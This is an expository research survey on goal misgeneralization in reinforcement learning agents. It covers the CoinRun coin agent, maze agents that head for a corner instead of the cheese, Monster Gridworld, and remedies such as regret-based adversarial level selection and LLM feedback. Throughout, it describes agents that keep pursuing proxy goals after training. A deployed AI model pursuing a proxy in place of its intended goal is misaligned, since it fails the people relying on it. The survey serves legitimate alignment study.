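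Retraining does not show what the misgeneralizing network itself detects. In *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network*, Mini, Grietzer and colleagues (2023) examined this in one of Langosco and colleagues' maze agents, a network with 3.5 million parameters. They tested it in about 5,000 mazes where it had to choose between the cheese and the top right corner. It reached the cheese in about 71 percent of them, more often when the cheese was close by.

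A layer about halfway through this network has 128 channels. Each channel is a 16-by-16 grid of numbers, called activations, which the network computes anew for every screen. Positions in the grid correspond roughly to positions in the maze. Mini and colleagues found eleven channels with positive activations at the location of the cheese, and when they moved the cheese, those activations moved too.

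To check that the channels affected behaviour, they replaced the activations in all eleven with activations from another maze. The agent's most likely move at the fork between cheese and corner changed in 40 percent of 200 mazes when the cheese in the other maze was in a different place, compared with 11 percent when it was in the same place. The channels therefore influence the agent mainly through the position of the cheese, though they seem to carry some other information too.

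Mini and colleagues could also redirect the agent by changing just one of 32,768 activations. Setting a single value in one channel to +5.5 often sent the agent past the real cheese to the corresponding part of the maze. The edit worked less well for places far from the route to the corner, and placing real cheese somewhere attracted the agent more strongly than any edit. The network probably has other mechanisms for tracking cheese that they did not find.

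In another test, the researchers recorded the network's activations in a maze with and without cheese, then subtracted the difference from its activations while the agent played. The agent then often behaved as if the cheese were invisible. Adding the difference instead did not make the agent more likely to go for the cheese.

This is strong evidence that the network detects the cheese and can act on it, yet often goes to the corner. The channels may hold only the cheese's location, and any motive to seek it may lie elsewhere in the network. That distinction matters for theories of how networks form goals, but the network has a cheese feature in either case.

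However, unlike in the basic cheese experiment, the cheese in this agent's training could appear anywhere in a five-by-five region at the top right. The agent had to locate the cheese within that region to earn its reward, so we should expect its network to detect cheese. Langosco and colleagues also trained agents with the cheese in a fixed corner square or a two-by-two region, and Mini and colleagues report that these agents did not pursue cheese outside the five-by-five corner. Those agents are closer to the coin agent, and the eleven channels are not evidence about them.

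### A coin that leaves little trace

The CoinRun evidence suggests the opposite. Trinh and colleagues trained two controllers to decide when to call the expert. One received the screen, and the other received only the output of the misgeneralizing agent's second-to-last layer. The controller with the screen called the expert 11.4 percent of the time when a coin was present and never when it was absent. The other called the expert 6.1 percent of the time with a coin present and 13.4 percent without one. It tended to do so near ledges, where coins often lay, and the coin's position seemed to make no difference.

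Trinh and colleagues suggest that the agent's internal state does not represent the coin at all. This is slightly stronger than their test supports, because a controller may not use all the information it has, and earlier layers may detect a coin even if later layers don't use that information. Langosco and colleagues mapped which pixels most affected the critic's estimate, and the maps occasionally highlighted the coin. But the critic's estimates were about the same with and without a coin, so any representation of the coin had little effect on them.

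If Trinh and colleagues are right, the trained coin agent resembles the learner that could register "at end" but not "at coin". The resemblance depends on what we count as a hypothesis. Suppose an engineer froze every layer except the last and retrained that layer on levels with moved coins. No setting of that layer's weights could make the agent respond to a coin, so model misspecification would be the right diagnosis. In the original training, all the weights could change, so the network could have learned to detect coins. The agent lacked a coin detector because of what it had learned, not because of its architecture.

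### When the agent could not see the goal

In Langosco and colleagues' second maze experiment, part of the problem was a limit on the agent's input. The agent, trained to reach a yellow line, chose a yellow gem over a red line 89 percent of the time. Ramanauskas and Şimşek (2023), in *Colour versus Shape Goal Misgeneralization in Reinforcement Learning*, noticed that the software shrank each image from 512 by 512 pixels to 64 by 64 before the agent received it. In the largest mazes, this left each square two or three pixels wide. In a sample of 100 levels, the line disappeared entirely in about half, and the gem in about 20 percent.

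An agent with no preference would go to whichever object it could see and choose evenly when it could see both or neither. The share of levels in which the gem is visible is 30 percentage points higher than the share for the line, so this agent would reach the gem about 65 percent of the time. That is well above half but far short of 89 percent, so poor visibility could explain some of the apparent preference but probably not all of it.

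Ramanauskas and Şimşek then built a simpler maze in which both objects were always visible, and the first agent they trained there still preferred the gem. Abdel Sadek and colleagues gave their agents a grid with a separate channel for the cheese's position, so the cheese could not disappear from view. These agents still went to the corner if the cheese had rarely been elsewhere during training.

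The disappearing line must have affected training as well. In roughly half of the original levels, the agent could not directly follow the policy "go to the yellow line", because nothing on its screen showed where the line was. Ramanauskas and Şimşek suggest that it may have learned a fallback, such as following the left-hand wall. Model misspecification is a fair description for those levels, and more levels of the same kind would not have helped.

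### Measuring what no training could fix

Abdel Sadek and colleagues provide a way to separate this kind of shortfall from the kind that better training could remove. Let $\Phi$ be the set of policies available to an agent, and $V(\pi;\Lambda)$ the average return of policy $\pi$ over levels drawn from a distribution $\Lambda$. The regret $G_\Phi(\pi;\Lambda)$ is the average amount by which $\pi$ falls short of the best available policy for each level. They prove that

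$$G_\Phi(\pi;\Lambda) = \Big[\max_{\pi'\in\Phi} V(\pi';\Lambda) - V(\pi;\Lambda)\Big] + \min_{\pi'\in\Phi} G_\Phi(\pi';\Lambda).$$

The bracket is what the agent loses by not using the best single policy for the whole distribution. The last term, called irreducible regret, is what even that policy loses.

Suppose cheese worth 1 is equally likely to be at the end of a left or right passage, the agent can't see it, and there is time to enter only one passage. Always going the same way earns 1 in half the levels, and no available policy averages more than 0.5. An agent that always goes right therefore has an average regret of 0.5, all of it irreducible, though in a level with the cheese on the left it looks just like an agent with a misgeneralized goal. If the agent can see the cheese, a policy that averages 1 becomes available, and training could remove the 0.5 regret of always going right.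 By this measure, most of the coin agent's regret is removable, because retraining the same network removed much of it.

Lack of memory restricts $\Phi$ in a similar way. Langosco and colleagues' agents received one frame at a time and had no memory, so their action probabilities were always the same for identical screens. Once a coin scrolls out of view, such an agent's moves can't depend on having passed it. This would matter in levels that require backtracking, but it doesn't explain why the agent runs past a coin in plain view.

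The formula holds for any set of policies, so $\Phi$ can also be the set of policies that a small network can compute. Finding a route to one fixed corner is easier than finding a route to any square where cheese might be, so a network could be large enough for the first task but too small for the second. Such a network would keep missing cheese however often training moved the cheese. The maze network doesn't seem to be that small, since a version with a quarter as many channels in each layer also learned to reach the cheese in nearly every training maze. But the cheese stayed near the corner in those mazes, so this shows only that the network had more capacity than they required.

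### Experiments that would separate the causes

An experiment that varies the network's capacity would reveal little unless it also moved the coin to different places in different levels. If the coin is always at the end, coin-seeking and end-seeking earn the same reward, however large the network is. A larger network might happen to learn a different goal, but so might another small network with a different inductive bias.

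| Learner and training levels | If the original learner was too limited | If the original levels left the goal open |
|---|---|---|
| Original learner, coin always at the end | Misses moved coins | May miss moved coins |
| Original learner, some coins moved | Still misses them | Can learn to get them |
| Less limited learner, coin always at the end | May miss them | May miss them |
| Less limited learner, some coins moved | Can learn to get them | Can learn to get them |

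The diagnoses differ most clearly on how the original learner would do on levels with moved coins, a combination Langosco and colleagues tested in CoinRun. If that learner had failed, experimenters could next have relaxed one limit at a time by adding channels to the network, rendering the same levels in finer detail, or adding a memory and including levels where remembering helps.

Existing comparisons change too much at once to isolate the effect of image resolution. Brown and Young gave their agents 128-by-128-pixel images of mazes only eight squares wide, so objects were much larger than in the line-and-gem maze. Their agents generalized more by shape than by colour, the reverse of the earlier preference. The finer images may have contributed, but the objects, mazes and rewards were also different.

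Even a well-controlled change to an agent's input can give misleading results. In a maze where the cheese normally lay on a dish, Abdel Sadek and colleagues varied how many channels encoded the dish's position. The extra channels were copies and added no information, yet they made conventionally trained agents considerably more likely to pursue the dish. Enlarging the coin could likewise change the agent's inductive bias as well as what it can see.

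If the agent failed on levels with moved coins, the network might still be able to represent a coin-seeking policy that reinforcement learning did not find. Experimenters could check this by training the network to copy the moves of an agent that already seeks coins. If it copied them well in unfamiliar levels, its capacity, input and memory were sufficient, and reinforcement learning had failed to find the policy.

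## Whether training separated the two goals

In its strict form, the underspecification account says the agent learned the wrong goal because seeking the coin and running to the end earned exactly the same reward in the original levels. If that is the whole explanation, training on levels where the two goals earn different rewards should correct the agent's goal. A little such training was enough in CoinRun, but in several other games the agent kept pursuing the proxy goal after a good deal of it.

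### A few moved coins and a lot of moved cheese

Langosco and colleagues varied how often the CoinRun generator placed the coin at random. Random placement in 2 percent of the training levels (about 2,000 of 100,000), the lowest rate they tried above zero, made the agent far less likely to run past the coin, and higher rates helped more. Shah and colleagues varied the coins' position only near the end of the level, at 80, 90 or 100 percent of its length, and the resulting agent went for coins anywhere in the level.

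The maze agent's reliance on location was harder to remove. Langosco and colleagues placed the cheese at random within a region in the upper right of the maze and trained agents with regions of size 1 to 16. Agents trained with larger regions did better when the cheese could be anywhere, but they kept using location as a proxy until the region was quite large.

This is odd if the only thing that matters is how many training levels separate the two goals. If the cheese were equally likely to be in any square of a five-by-five region, it would be outside the exact corner in 96 percent of levels, whereas the coin was moved in 2 percent of CoinRun levels.

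A likely explanation is that these levels, in which the cheese moves by only a few squares, rule out only the crudest proxy goal. An agent that goes to the corner square and stops there would often miss the cheese, but one that heads for the upper right and goes to the cheese once it is close would earn nearly full reward in every training level. Whether a level is a distinguishing level therefore depends on which proxy goal is meant.

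By the same logic, coins in the last fifth of a CoinRun level should have left a similar policy intact, yet Shah and colleagues' agent learned to seek coins everywhere. One difference that may matter is that a CoinRun agent sees only the part of the level around it, so a screen with a coin looks much the same at 40 percent of the level's length as at 80. A maze agent has to take a different route from the start to reach cheese in the far corner.

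### Goals that were never tied

In Langosco and colleagues' game of keys and chests, the agent earned a reward only for opening chests. Collecting keys was an imperfect proxy for this goal even in training, but it worked well there because keys were scarce. When keys became plentiful, the agent made detours to collect surplus ones, which lowered its discounted return. Occasionally it spent the rest of an episode trying to reach the keys in its own inventory, which the game draws in a corner of the screen.

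Shah and colleagues built a clearer case, called Monster Gridworld. An agent moves on a 14-by-14 grid with five apples, five shields and five monsters that chase it. The agent gains 1 point for each apple it collects. It loses 1 point when a monster catches it, unless it has a shield, in which case the monster and the shield disappear. The best policy is to concentrate on shields while monsters remain and on apples once the monsters are gone.

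Some agents were trained on 25-step episodes, in which monsters were almost always present. In 200-step test episodes, these agents often destroyed all the monsters early, which made further shields useless. They kept collecting shields anyway, and ate fewer apples than agents trained on 200-step episodes. Their behaviour fell between pursuing the intended goal and always preferring shields. Agents trained on 100-step episodes, which included stretches without monsters, behaved almost exactly like those trained on 200-step episodes. For each result, Shah and colleagues discarded the best and worst of ten training runs and averaged the other eight.

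Shah and colleagues point out that the short episodes contained enough information to tell the goals apart. The agents ate some apples, earning a point for each, and never earned a point for a shield. A program that estimated a reward function from this experience could have inferred that shields give no reward. If it had then planned its moves, it would have headed for the apples as soon as the last monster disappeared.

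The trained agents did not plan this way. Training adjusted their policy in the situations they encountered, and they hardly ever encountered a grid without monsters. The data were therefore enough to identify the rewards for apples and shields, but barely constrained the policy in situations where the two goals conflict. Langosco and colleagues remark that the mapping from state to reward is underspecified. This is true of CoinRun, where no agent had ever touched a coin halfway along a level, but in Monster Gridworld only the policy was underspecified.

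Sometimes an agent's own behavior creates the situations that separate the two goals. In another of Shah and colleagues' games, an agent earns a point for each tree it chops, and trees grow back more slowly when few are left. The agent learns continuously, with no resets and no separate test. At first it was so clumsy that chopping faster always earned more points, so its experience did not distinguish "chop as fast as possible" from "chop sustainably". As its skill improved, it usually cut down every tree and then earned almost nothing for a long time, until it learned to leave small stands of trees uncut. When Shah and colleagues set the minimum regrowth rate to zero, the forest never recovered, so the evidence against the proxy goal came too late for the agent to use.

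### How rare is too rare

The theorem by Abdel Sadek and colleagues on nearly optimal training explains how an agent can still pursue a proxy goal after training on some levels that distinguish it from the intended goal. If returns are scaled to lie between 0 and 1, a policy that always pursues the proxy goal has an average return at most $\alpha$ below the best possible, where $\alpha$ is the share of training levels that distinguish the two goals. Training that stops within $\varepsilon$ of the best average return may therefore produce this policy whenever $\alpha \le \varepsilon$.

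The full statement, Theorem 1, also covers how badly such a policy can do in deployment. A level is $C$-distinguishing if some policy that is optimal for the proxy goal falls more than $C$ short of the best return there. If every distinguishing level is $C$-distinguishing, and these levels make up a share $\beta$ of the deployment levels, then training may return a policy that falls more than $\beta C$ short of the best return in deployment. The proof uses a policy that is optimal for the proxy goal everywhere, loses more than $C$ in each distinguishing level, and loses nothing in the others.

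Suppose $\alpha = 0.01$ and $\varepsilon = 0.02$, and the best policy averages 0.90 in training. Training may return any policy that averages at least 0.88. The proxy-seeking policy matches the best policy in 9,900 of every 10,000 training levels. Even if it lost a full point in each of the other 100, it would still average 0.89, which is above the cut-off. If every deployment level is distinguishing and $C$ is 0.5, the same policy falls more than 0.5 short of the best policy in deployment.

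The condition $\alpha \le \varepsilon$ is sufficient but not necessary for a proxy-seeking policy to remain a possible outcome of training. If the policy loses $L$ on average in the distinguishing levels, its overall shortfall in training is $\alpha L$, so it remains possible as long as $\alpha L \le \varepsilon$. With $L = 0.5$ and $\varepsilon = 0.02$, this holds when at most 4 percent of the levels are distinguishing.

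Mixed policies, which ignore the cheese in only some distinguishing levels, can persist at even higher values of $\alpha$. At $\alpha = 0.05$ and $L = 1$, ignoring the cheese in every distinguishing level would give an expected loss of 0.05, which is over the limit, but ignoring it in two fifths of them would give 0.02, which is just within it. We should therefore expect the failure to fade as distinguishing levels become more common, instead of vanishing at a threshold. Abdel Sadek and colleagues saw roughly this pattern when they tested agents on 122 copies of one maze that differed only in where the cheese was. Agents trained with more distinguishing levels found the cheese in more of the positions, though some still missed it in certain positions.

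### Letting an adversary choose the levels

If distinguishing levels are too rare, one remedy is to train on them more often. Abdel Sadek and colleagues propose an adversary that does this by choosing levels with high regret, meaning the agent's return is far below the best possible.

Abdel Sadek and colleagues tried a simpler adversary that looks for levels where the agent earns little reward. In one of their maze environments, walls cut the mouse off from the cheese in about 80 percent of the levels this adversary chose, compared with about 18 percent of ordinary training levels. Agents trained this way did not become competent even in ordinary levels. An adversary guided by regret would not favor unsolvable levels, because no policy could do better in them and so their regret is zero.

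Minimax regret training minimizes the policy's regret on the mixture of levels that the adversary chooses to make that regret as high as possible. By Theorem 2, any policy whose worst-case regret is within $\varepsilon$ of the minimum comes within $\varepsilon$ of the best return in deployment, whatever the proxy goal and however rare distinguishing levels were in the original mixture.

The proof is short. The deployment mixture $\Lambda_{\text{deploy}}$ is one of those the adversary could have chosen, so the regret of such a policy $\pi$ there is no higher than its worst-case regret:

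$$G(\pi;\Lambda_{\text{deploy}}) \;\le\; \max_{\Lambda} G(\pi;\Lambda) \;\le\; \min_{\pi'}\max_{\Lambda} G(\pi';\Lambda) + \varepsilon.$$

Some policy plays every level perfectly, so the minimum on the right is zero and the regret is at most $\varepsilon$. If the adversary finds only a nearly worst mixture, the bound grows by the difference between that mixture's regret and the worst mixture's.

The claim that the minimum is zero rests on an assumption of realizability. The theorem lets a policy observe the whole level and respond to it in any way at all, so some policy is bound to be perfect everywhere. Real agents have a restricted set of policies $\Phi$, limited by what they can see, remember or compute. For them, Abdel Sadek and colleagues prove a weaker bound of $\varepsilon + g$, where

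$$g = \min_{\pi\in\Phi}\max_{\Lambda} G_\Phi(\pi;\Lambda) \;-\; \min_{\pi\in\Phi} G_\Phi(\pi;\Lambda_{\text{deploy}}).$$

The first term is the lowest worst-case regret that any available policy can achieve, and the second is the lowest regret available in deployment.

A single kind of forced guess can make $g$ large. Suppose some of the adversary's levels hide the cheese in one of two passages, as in the earlier example, so no available policy can get its worst-case regret below 0.5. Suppose also that every deployment maze has the cheese in plain view, and that an available policy could solve them all perfectly. Then $g$ is 0.5, and the theorem permits an agent that ignores the cheese in half of those mazes. Once regret in the other levels is below 0.5, the agent has no incentive to reduce it further. Abdel Sadek and colleagues note that a refined rule, which keeps reducing regret in other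 levels when the worst case can't improve, would address this.

The theorem also assumes that the adversary can reach the deployment levels and that the reward is reliable there. This is the other sense of realizability, which CoinRun's generator failed to satisfy because it never moved the coin. The misspecification view explains little about how the coin agent went wrong, but it identifies two conditions that this remedy depends on. The condition on policies seems acceptable for CoinRun, since retraining showed that the network can learn to seek coins, but both conditions are doubtful for a robot in a busy house.

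### What the adversaries achieved

Abdel Sadek and colleagues tested these ideas in three maze games, with walls placed at random on a 13-by-13 grid. In Cheese in the Corner, the cheese is usually in the top left corner. In Cheese on a Dish, it is usually on a dish, and touching either object ends the episode. In their version of Keys and Chests, ordinary levels have 3 keys and 10 chests, while distinguishing levels have 10 keys and 3 chests. They varied the share of distinguishing levels in training from one in 100,000 to one in ten, and also trained some agents with no distinguishing levels and others with only distinguishing levels.

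The experiments compared two kinds of adversary with the conventional method, domain randomization, which draws new training levels from a fixed mixture. Prioritized level replay stores the levels with the highest estimated regret and trains the agent on them repeatedly. ACCEL does the same but also makes edited copies of the stored levels. In the main experiments, its edits could change the walls or the mouse's starting point but could not turn an ordinary level into a distinguishing one.

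With domain randomization, agents in Cheese in the Corner and in Keys and Chests pursued the proxy goal until about 10 percent of the training levels were distinguishing. In Cheese on a Dish, about 1 percent was enough to prevent this. The agents that failed still did well in ordinary levels and scored highly on the proxy goal in distinguishing ones, so they had not lost their skills.

These thresholds depend on the experimental setup. The one for Cheese on a Dish comes from agents that received six copies of the dish's position, and it was lower with a single copy.

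The adversarial methods usually did better. In Cheese in the Corner, all of them produced agents that sought the cheese when 1 percent of the levels were distinguishing, while domain randomization failed at that share. One of these methods, prioritized level replay, can't invent levels. It sampled more levels to estimate regret, but it drew them from the same mixture and updated the agent for the same number of steps. The mixture therefore contained enough information to teach the intended goal, even though domain randomization failed to teach it.

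Longer training gradually eliminated the failure in Cheese on a Dish when one level in a thousand distinguished the two goals. But when such levels were rarer, domain randomization was still more prone to the failure after 1.5 billion steps than most of the adversarial methods were after 200 million.

The adversaries also had thresholds below which they found too few distinguishing levels to help, although under Theorem 2 they should succeed at any share. Their success depended heavily on how they estimated regret, which requires knowing the best possible return in a level. Abdel Sadek and colleagues tried two ways of getting this return. One was to solve each maze exactly with a separate algorithm. ACCEL with this exact solver was very robust in all three games, even when only one level in 100,000 was distinguishing. The other was to use the highest return the agent had achieved in the level,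 which needs no special knowledge of the game.

The second estimate, which measures regret against the agent's best past return in a level, failed badly in Keys and Chests, where ACCEL did worse than domain randomization. With only three chests in a maze, an agent rarely opens them quickly by luck. If it has always done badly in a level, its best past return there is also low, so the estimated regret is small and the adversary passes over levels the agent needs to train on. ACCEL's greater freedom seems to have made this worse by giving it more ways to follow a misleading estimate.

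### When no training level separates the goals

If $\alpha$ is zero, reweighting can't help, and the missing information has to come from elsewhere, such as the program that edits levels. Abdel Sadek and colleagues gave ACCEL additional edits that could move the cheese anywhere or change whether keys or chests were scarce. With these edits, ACCEL filled its store with distinguishing levels and prevented the failure, even though the original mixture contained no such levels. By writing these edits, the designers supplied the essential information that cheese can move, and the existing reward function supplied the rest.

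Designers who don't know what to vary in training may be able to find out by inspecting the agent, though someone still has to add the missing variation. The first decision tree in *Learning Tree-Based Models with Gradient Descent* came from training in which nothing moved. It was sufficient for that one layout but plainly did not encode the general task. The agent got stuck when the goal or the lava moved, so it is a less clean case of goal misgeneralization than the coin agent.

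A language model can also suggest what to vary. In *Reinforcement Learning from LLM Feedback to Counteract Goal Misgeneralization*, Nait El Barj and Sautory (2024) paused the training of a maze agent after two thirds of its 75 million steps and showed samples of its play to the language model GPT-4 Turbo. In 80 percent of queries, the model's responses noted that the cheese and its location were indistinguishable. The researchers then ran the agent in mazes with the cheese placed at random and collected the language model's preferences between runs for 1,800 pairs. They trained a network, called a reward model, to predict these preferences, then finished the agent's training in the original mazes with the reward model in place of the game's own reward.

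They compared the result with ordinary training for ten sizes of the region where the cheese could appear during training. The agent did better in randomized mazes for seven of the sizes and about equally well for the other three. The gain was largest at size 4, and there was no gain at size 1, where the cheese never moved.

In that last result, the reward model had learned from mazes where the cheese had been moved, so it could in principle penalize an agent for visiting the corner when the cheese was elsewhere. But the agent's remaining training took place in mazes where the cheese was always in the corner, so the penalty never applied. Adding information to the reward does little unless the agent also encounters situations where that information makes a difference. The method worked best when the training levels already separated the goals to some extent.

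The 2023 paper *CoinRun* approaches the same problem by keeping two candidate goals. Its agent first trained in ordinary levels, with the coin at the end. It then explored 50 levels where the coin had been moved, recording what it saw for the first 50 steps of each but receiving no rewards. An algorithm called ACE compared these images with the rewarded and unrewarded images from training and produced two reward functions, one for reaching the right-hand end and one for getting the coin.

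A person could then choose between the candidates by looking at one typical image for each, a choice that amounts to one bit of information. The agent trained for another 100,000 steps in levels with moved coins, using the chosen candidate as its reward. All agents in the comparison were tested on 50,000 new levels.

| Agent | Levels in which it got the coin |
|---|---|
| Simple rule of moving right, with random jumps | 55.50% |
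| Standard agent | 59.13% |
| ACE agent that maximizes the average of both candidates | 65.42% |
| ACE agent after a person chose the coin | 71.70% |

The new levels showed that the coin and the end of the level could be in different places, and the person's answer settled which one was the intended goal. Either piece of information would have been of little use without the other. Performance improved, but the best agent still missed the coin in more than a quarter of the levels. The algorithm is proprietary, so it is hard to say how it arrived at exactly the two candidates that were needed. A less tidy environment might have dozens of candidates, and one binary answer would not be enough to identify the right one.

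An agent can also get the information that separates the two goals by asking a mentor for help during deployment. In the experiment by Trinh and colleagues, the mentor was an expert that had trained with moved coins. They tried several signals for when the agent should ask. With five of them, the agent asked when its choice of action looked uncertain. Two others used a program that detects unusual inputs, applied either to the screen or to the agent's internal representation of it.

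Every signal for when to ask the expert for help improved results, but asking at random moments beat all the signals based on uncertainty and did about as well as those based on unusual inputs. The agent using uncertainty mostly asked at the right-hand wall, after it had passed the coin. Random requests also came early in the level, when the expert could still steer the agent to the coin. The benefit therefore came from the expert's knowledge of moved coins, and the agent's signals for when to ask contributed little or nothing.

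Written instructions may also supply information that separates the two goals. Giulio Starace's master's thesis, *Addressing goal misgeneralization with natural language interfaces* (2023), investigates giving agents a description of their task in ordinary language, with the aim of shifting their inductive bias towards the intended goal. An agent told to "get the coin" has information that the original rewards lacked, provided it has learned elsewhere what a coin is and that such instructions matter.

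### From underspecified to weakly specified

Training left the two goals strictly tied in the basic coin and cheese experiments, but in few of the others in this group. D'Amour and colleagues' definition of underspecification is wider than a strict tie, because it covers all predictors whose risk is close to the best attainable. Under that definition, a training procedure can be underspecified even if its full data single out one answer.

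Those cases are better called "weakly specified", because training favours the intended goal by too little for the procedure to act on reliably. Choosing better among the same levels can help a weakly specified agent, as prioritized replay did, but it can't help when training favours neither goal.

| Case | Evidence against the proxy in training | What helped |
|---|---|---|
| CoinRun, coin always at the end | None | Moving 2% of coins |
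| Maze, cheese within a corner region | Plenty against the exact corner, little against the general area | A much larger region |
| Monster Gridworld, 25-step episodes | Rewards for apples and none for shields, but hardly any time without monsters | Longer episodes |
| Cheese in the Corner, 1% of levels distinguishing | Present but rare | Replaying levels with high regret |

Without a limit, the wider term would cover every failure to find the best policy. Theorem 1 doesn't provide one, because $\varepsilon$ stands for however far training falls short, and Abdel Sadek and colleagues did not measure it independently of the failures it is meant to explain. A reasonable test is how much training reward an agent loses by pursuing the proxy goal. In Cheese in the Corner with 1 percent of levels distinguishing, an agent that ignores the cheese can lose at most a hundredth of the maximum return,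 so it is fair to say that training barely specified the goal. Just below the 10 percent threshold, it can lose almost a tenth. An agent that gives up that much reward has had a fairly clear signal, and its failure is due more to the training method than to ambiguity in the levels.

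## What picks the goal when training leaves it open

In the original CoinRun levels, coin-seeking and end-seeking earned the same reward, so something other than reward determined which one the agent learned. If the outcome were due to chance, retraining with new random seeds should sometimes have produced a coin-seeker. D'Amour and colleagues test for underspecification by looking for this kind of variation between seeds, but Langosco and colleagues report the same failure across several seeds in each of their games.

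### How a strong bias hides a tie

Two goals that earn the same reward in training may not be equally likely to be learned. Suppose a training procedure produces an agent that seeks the end of the level in 95 percent of runs and an agent that seeks the coin in the rest. If an experimenter did five runs, there would be a 77 percent chance that every agent sought the end, and the experimenter would probably conclude that the procedure always produces that goal. With a hundred runs, the chance that all the agents had the same goal would be less than 1 percent.

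A few matching runs can't rule out a strong inductive bias. To tell whether the outcome is arbitrary or predictable, experimenters have to train enough agents to estimate how often each goal appears and test what changes those frequencies.

### Yellow lines and colour channels

Langosco and colleagues trained an agent to reach a yellow line that could be anywhere in a maze, so position can't explain what it later chose. Given a yellow gem and a red line, the agent chose the gem in 89 percent of 102 cases, excluding those where the only route to the gem ran through the line. It seems to prefer colour over shape.

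Ramanauskas and Şimşek trained over 1,000 agents to find out where the preference came from. They used a simpler maze, 5 squares wide, that kept both objects visible and cut the time for a training run from about 40 hours on a graphics processor to 40 minutes. They gave the objects pure colours and removed dead ends so that an agent could always reach one object without crossing the other.

The researchers trained 100 agents on the yellow line, changing only the seed, which set both the initial weights and the training levels. Each agent played 1,000 new levels. A competent agent needed about 4 steps to reach an object, while an agent moving at random needed about 96, so episode length showed whether an agent had kept its skills. An agent heading for one object stepped on the other by accident about 20 percent of the time, so a score of 80 percent indicated a full preference.

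Most agents strongly preferred the yellow gem to the red line, as in the original experiment, though several competent agents had no preference. When Ramanauskas and Şimşek replaced the red line with a green one, many agents preferred the line instead, while others still preferred the gem. Agents trained by the same procedure, and equally good at the training task, had learned different goals.

One explanation depends on how a computer stores colour. An image reaches the network as three grids of numbers, for red, green and blue. Yellow is full red plus full green, so a network can find a yellow line using either the red or the green grid, and training doesn't favour one over the other. A network that relies on the green grid can't distinguish a green line from the yellow line it was trained on, while a network that relies on the red grid can. Agents that seem to follow shape and agents that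 seem to follow colour may therefore all be detecting the goal through a single grid, but not the same one.

This doesn't explain why so few agents preferred the red line. Ramanauskas and Şimşek suspected the background textures, whose colours are unevenly distributed over the three grids. With plain black backgrounds, the red and green lines gave much more similar results. They also tested whether one preference predicted another. An agent that relies on green should choose a green line over a red one, and the yellow gem over a red line, which it can't see. Across the 100 agents trained on black backgrounds, the first preference explained 56 percent of the variation in the second ($R^2 = 0.56$).

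The relationship is substantial but leaves nearly half the variation unexplained. One agent preferred the green line to the red line and the red line to the yellow gem, which suggests it had also learned something about shape.

Another result counts more directly against the explanation. Ramanauskas and Şimşek trained 100 agents on a red line against black, which appears only in the red grid. A yellow line looks identical in that grid, so these agents should have preferred it to a red gem. They split roughly evenly between the two, and the researchers say they can't explain why. The green in the yellow line may have led some agents to avoid it. In other tests, agents trained on red seemed to avoid green and blue lines, perhaps because they treated them as walls. Nobody has checked whether this accounts for the even split.

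Some outcomes were much rarer. Ramanauskas and Şimşek trained 512 agents on a white line, which appears in all three grids, and gave each 11 choices between pairs of objects. Only one agent strongly preferred a white gem to a yellow line while remaining highly competent. Another did worse than random play when both lines had a single pure colour. Sampling error can't easily produce a strong preference over 1,000 levels, although a search through so many measurements will always turn up oddities, and Ramanauskas and Şimşek dismiss one agent's circular preferences as a statistical artefact. If an outcome occurs once in 512 runs, a developer who trains ten agents has a 98 percent chance of missing it, and would need about 1,500 runs for a 95 percent chance of seeing it.

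The random seed determines which goal an individual agent learns, but how often agents learned each goal shifted when the background changed, even though the rewarded object was the same.

### Agents with a training history

Brown and Young asked whether someone who knows how an agent was trained can predict its preferences. Their agents moved through 8-by-8 mazes. Each maze contained one goal object, which was black, red or blue and shaped like a cross, diamond, plus or ring. The agent earned 1 point for reaching the goal and lost 0.1 points for every other step. An episode ended after 200 steps if the agent hadn't reached the goal.

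They trained one agent on each of the 12 objects for 3 million steps. They then trained copies of each agent for another 3 million steps, each copy on one of eight red or black objects. Their main analysis covered the resulting 108 agents, 12 with one stage of training and 96 with two. For their predictive model, they added agents that had trained with a second, worthless object in the maze, bringing the total to 298.

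At test time, every maze held two objects. Brown and Young added a new colour and two new shapes, which made 24 possible objects and 276 pairs, and ran each agent 100 times on each pair. Nothing in the main group's training had required a choice between objects, so these agents might have behaved erratically. To check, Brown and Young gave each object a score for each agent, using the Elo system that ranks chess players. If $A$ and $B$ have scores $V_A$ and $V_B$, the agent should reach $A$ first with probability

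$$\frac{1}{1 + 10^{-(V_A - V_B)/400}}.$$

If an agent preferred A to B, B to C, and C to A, no set of scores could fit its choices. Brown and Young calculated scores from three quarters of the pairs and used them to predict the rest. Excluding near-ties, the scores correctly predicted which object the agent reached more often in 89.73 percent of the held-out pairs. The agents' preferences in unfamiliar situations were therefore fairly coherent, although training had never rewarded coherence.

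Shape usually influenced these preferences more than colour. The cross had the strongest effect. Black had the weakest, perhaps because the maze walls were also black. But a feature's influence depended on which feature it was paired with. An agent trained on a red cross strongly preferred crosses to red objects, while an agent trained on a red diamond had a strong preference for red objects and only a weak one for diamonds.

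Agents also kept preferences from earlier training. After training on a blue diamond and then a red cross, an agent still strongly preferred blue objects and diamonds, although neither feature was rewarded in the second stage. When the two goals shared a feature, the agent's preference for that feature grew and blocked a preference for the new one. An agent trained on a red diamond and then a red cross came to value red more, but it valued crosses much less than an agent trained on the red cross alone. Reversing the order of two goals could change the final preferences considerably if the goals shared a feature, but made little difference if they didn't.

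### Simulating how a preference forms

Brown and Young explain these effects with a model called latent policy gradients, which simulates training using a few numbers instead of the network's 4.8 million weights.

The model describes an object by a list $\phi$ of ten entries, one for each colour and shape, with a 1 for each feature the object has. The agent's state of training is a list $w$ of ten numbers. A table of numbers $S$ connects them, so that the agent's value for an object is

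$$v = \phi \cdot S w.$$

When there is one object, the simulated agent reaches it with probability $\sigma(v) = 1/(1+e^{-v})$, where $v$ is the object's value. When there are two, it reaches each with probability proportional to $e^v$, and doing nothing counts as an option with value zero.

Training then changes $w$ in small steps that make the agent more likely to reach its goal. A second term in the objective, with strength $\tau$, rewards some randomness and keeps the values from growing forever. With a single object in the maze, each step is proportional to

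$$(1 - \tau v)\,\sigma(v)\,(1-\sigma(v))\,S^{T}\phi.$$

The last factor sets the direction. Through this factor, $S$ determines which features gain value fastest and how training on one feature affects another. The first factor shrinks to zero as $v$ approaches $1/\tau$, and learning stops. A second stage of training starts from the final $w$ of the first stage.

A simple example shows how this produces blocking. Suppose all features gain value equally fast, none affects another, every value starts at zero, and learning stops when the goal's total value reaches 4. Training on a red diamond gives red and diamond 2 each. If the agent then trains on a red cross, that object already has a value of 2 because it is red. Red and cross split the remaining 2 equally, so red ends at 3 and cross at 1. Without the first stage, cross would have reached 2. Diamond stays at 2 because nothing in the second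 stage lowers it.

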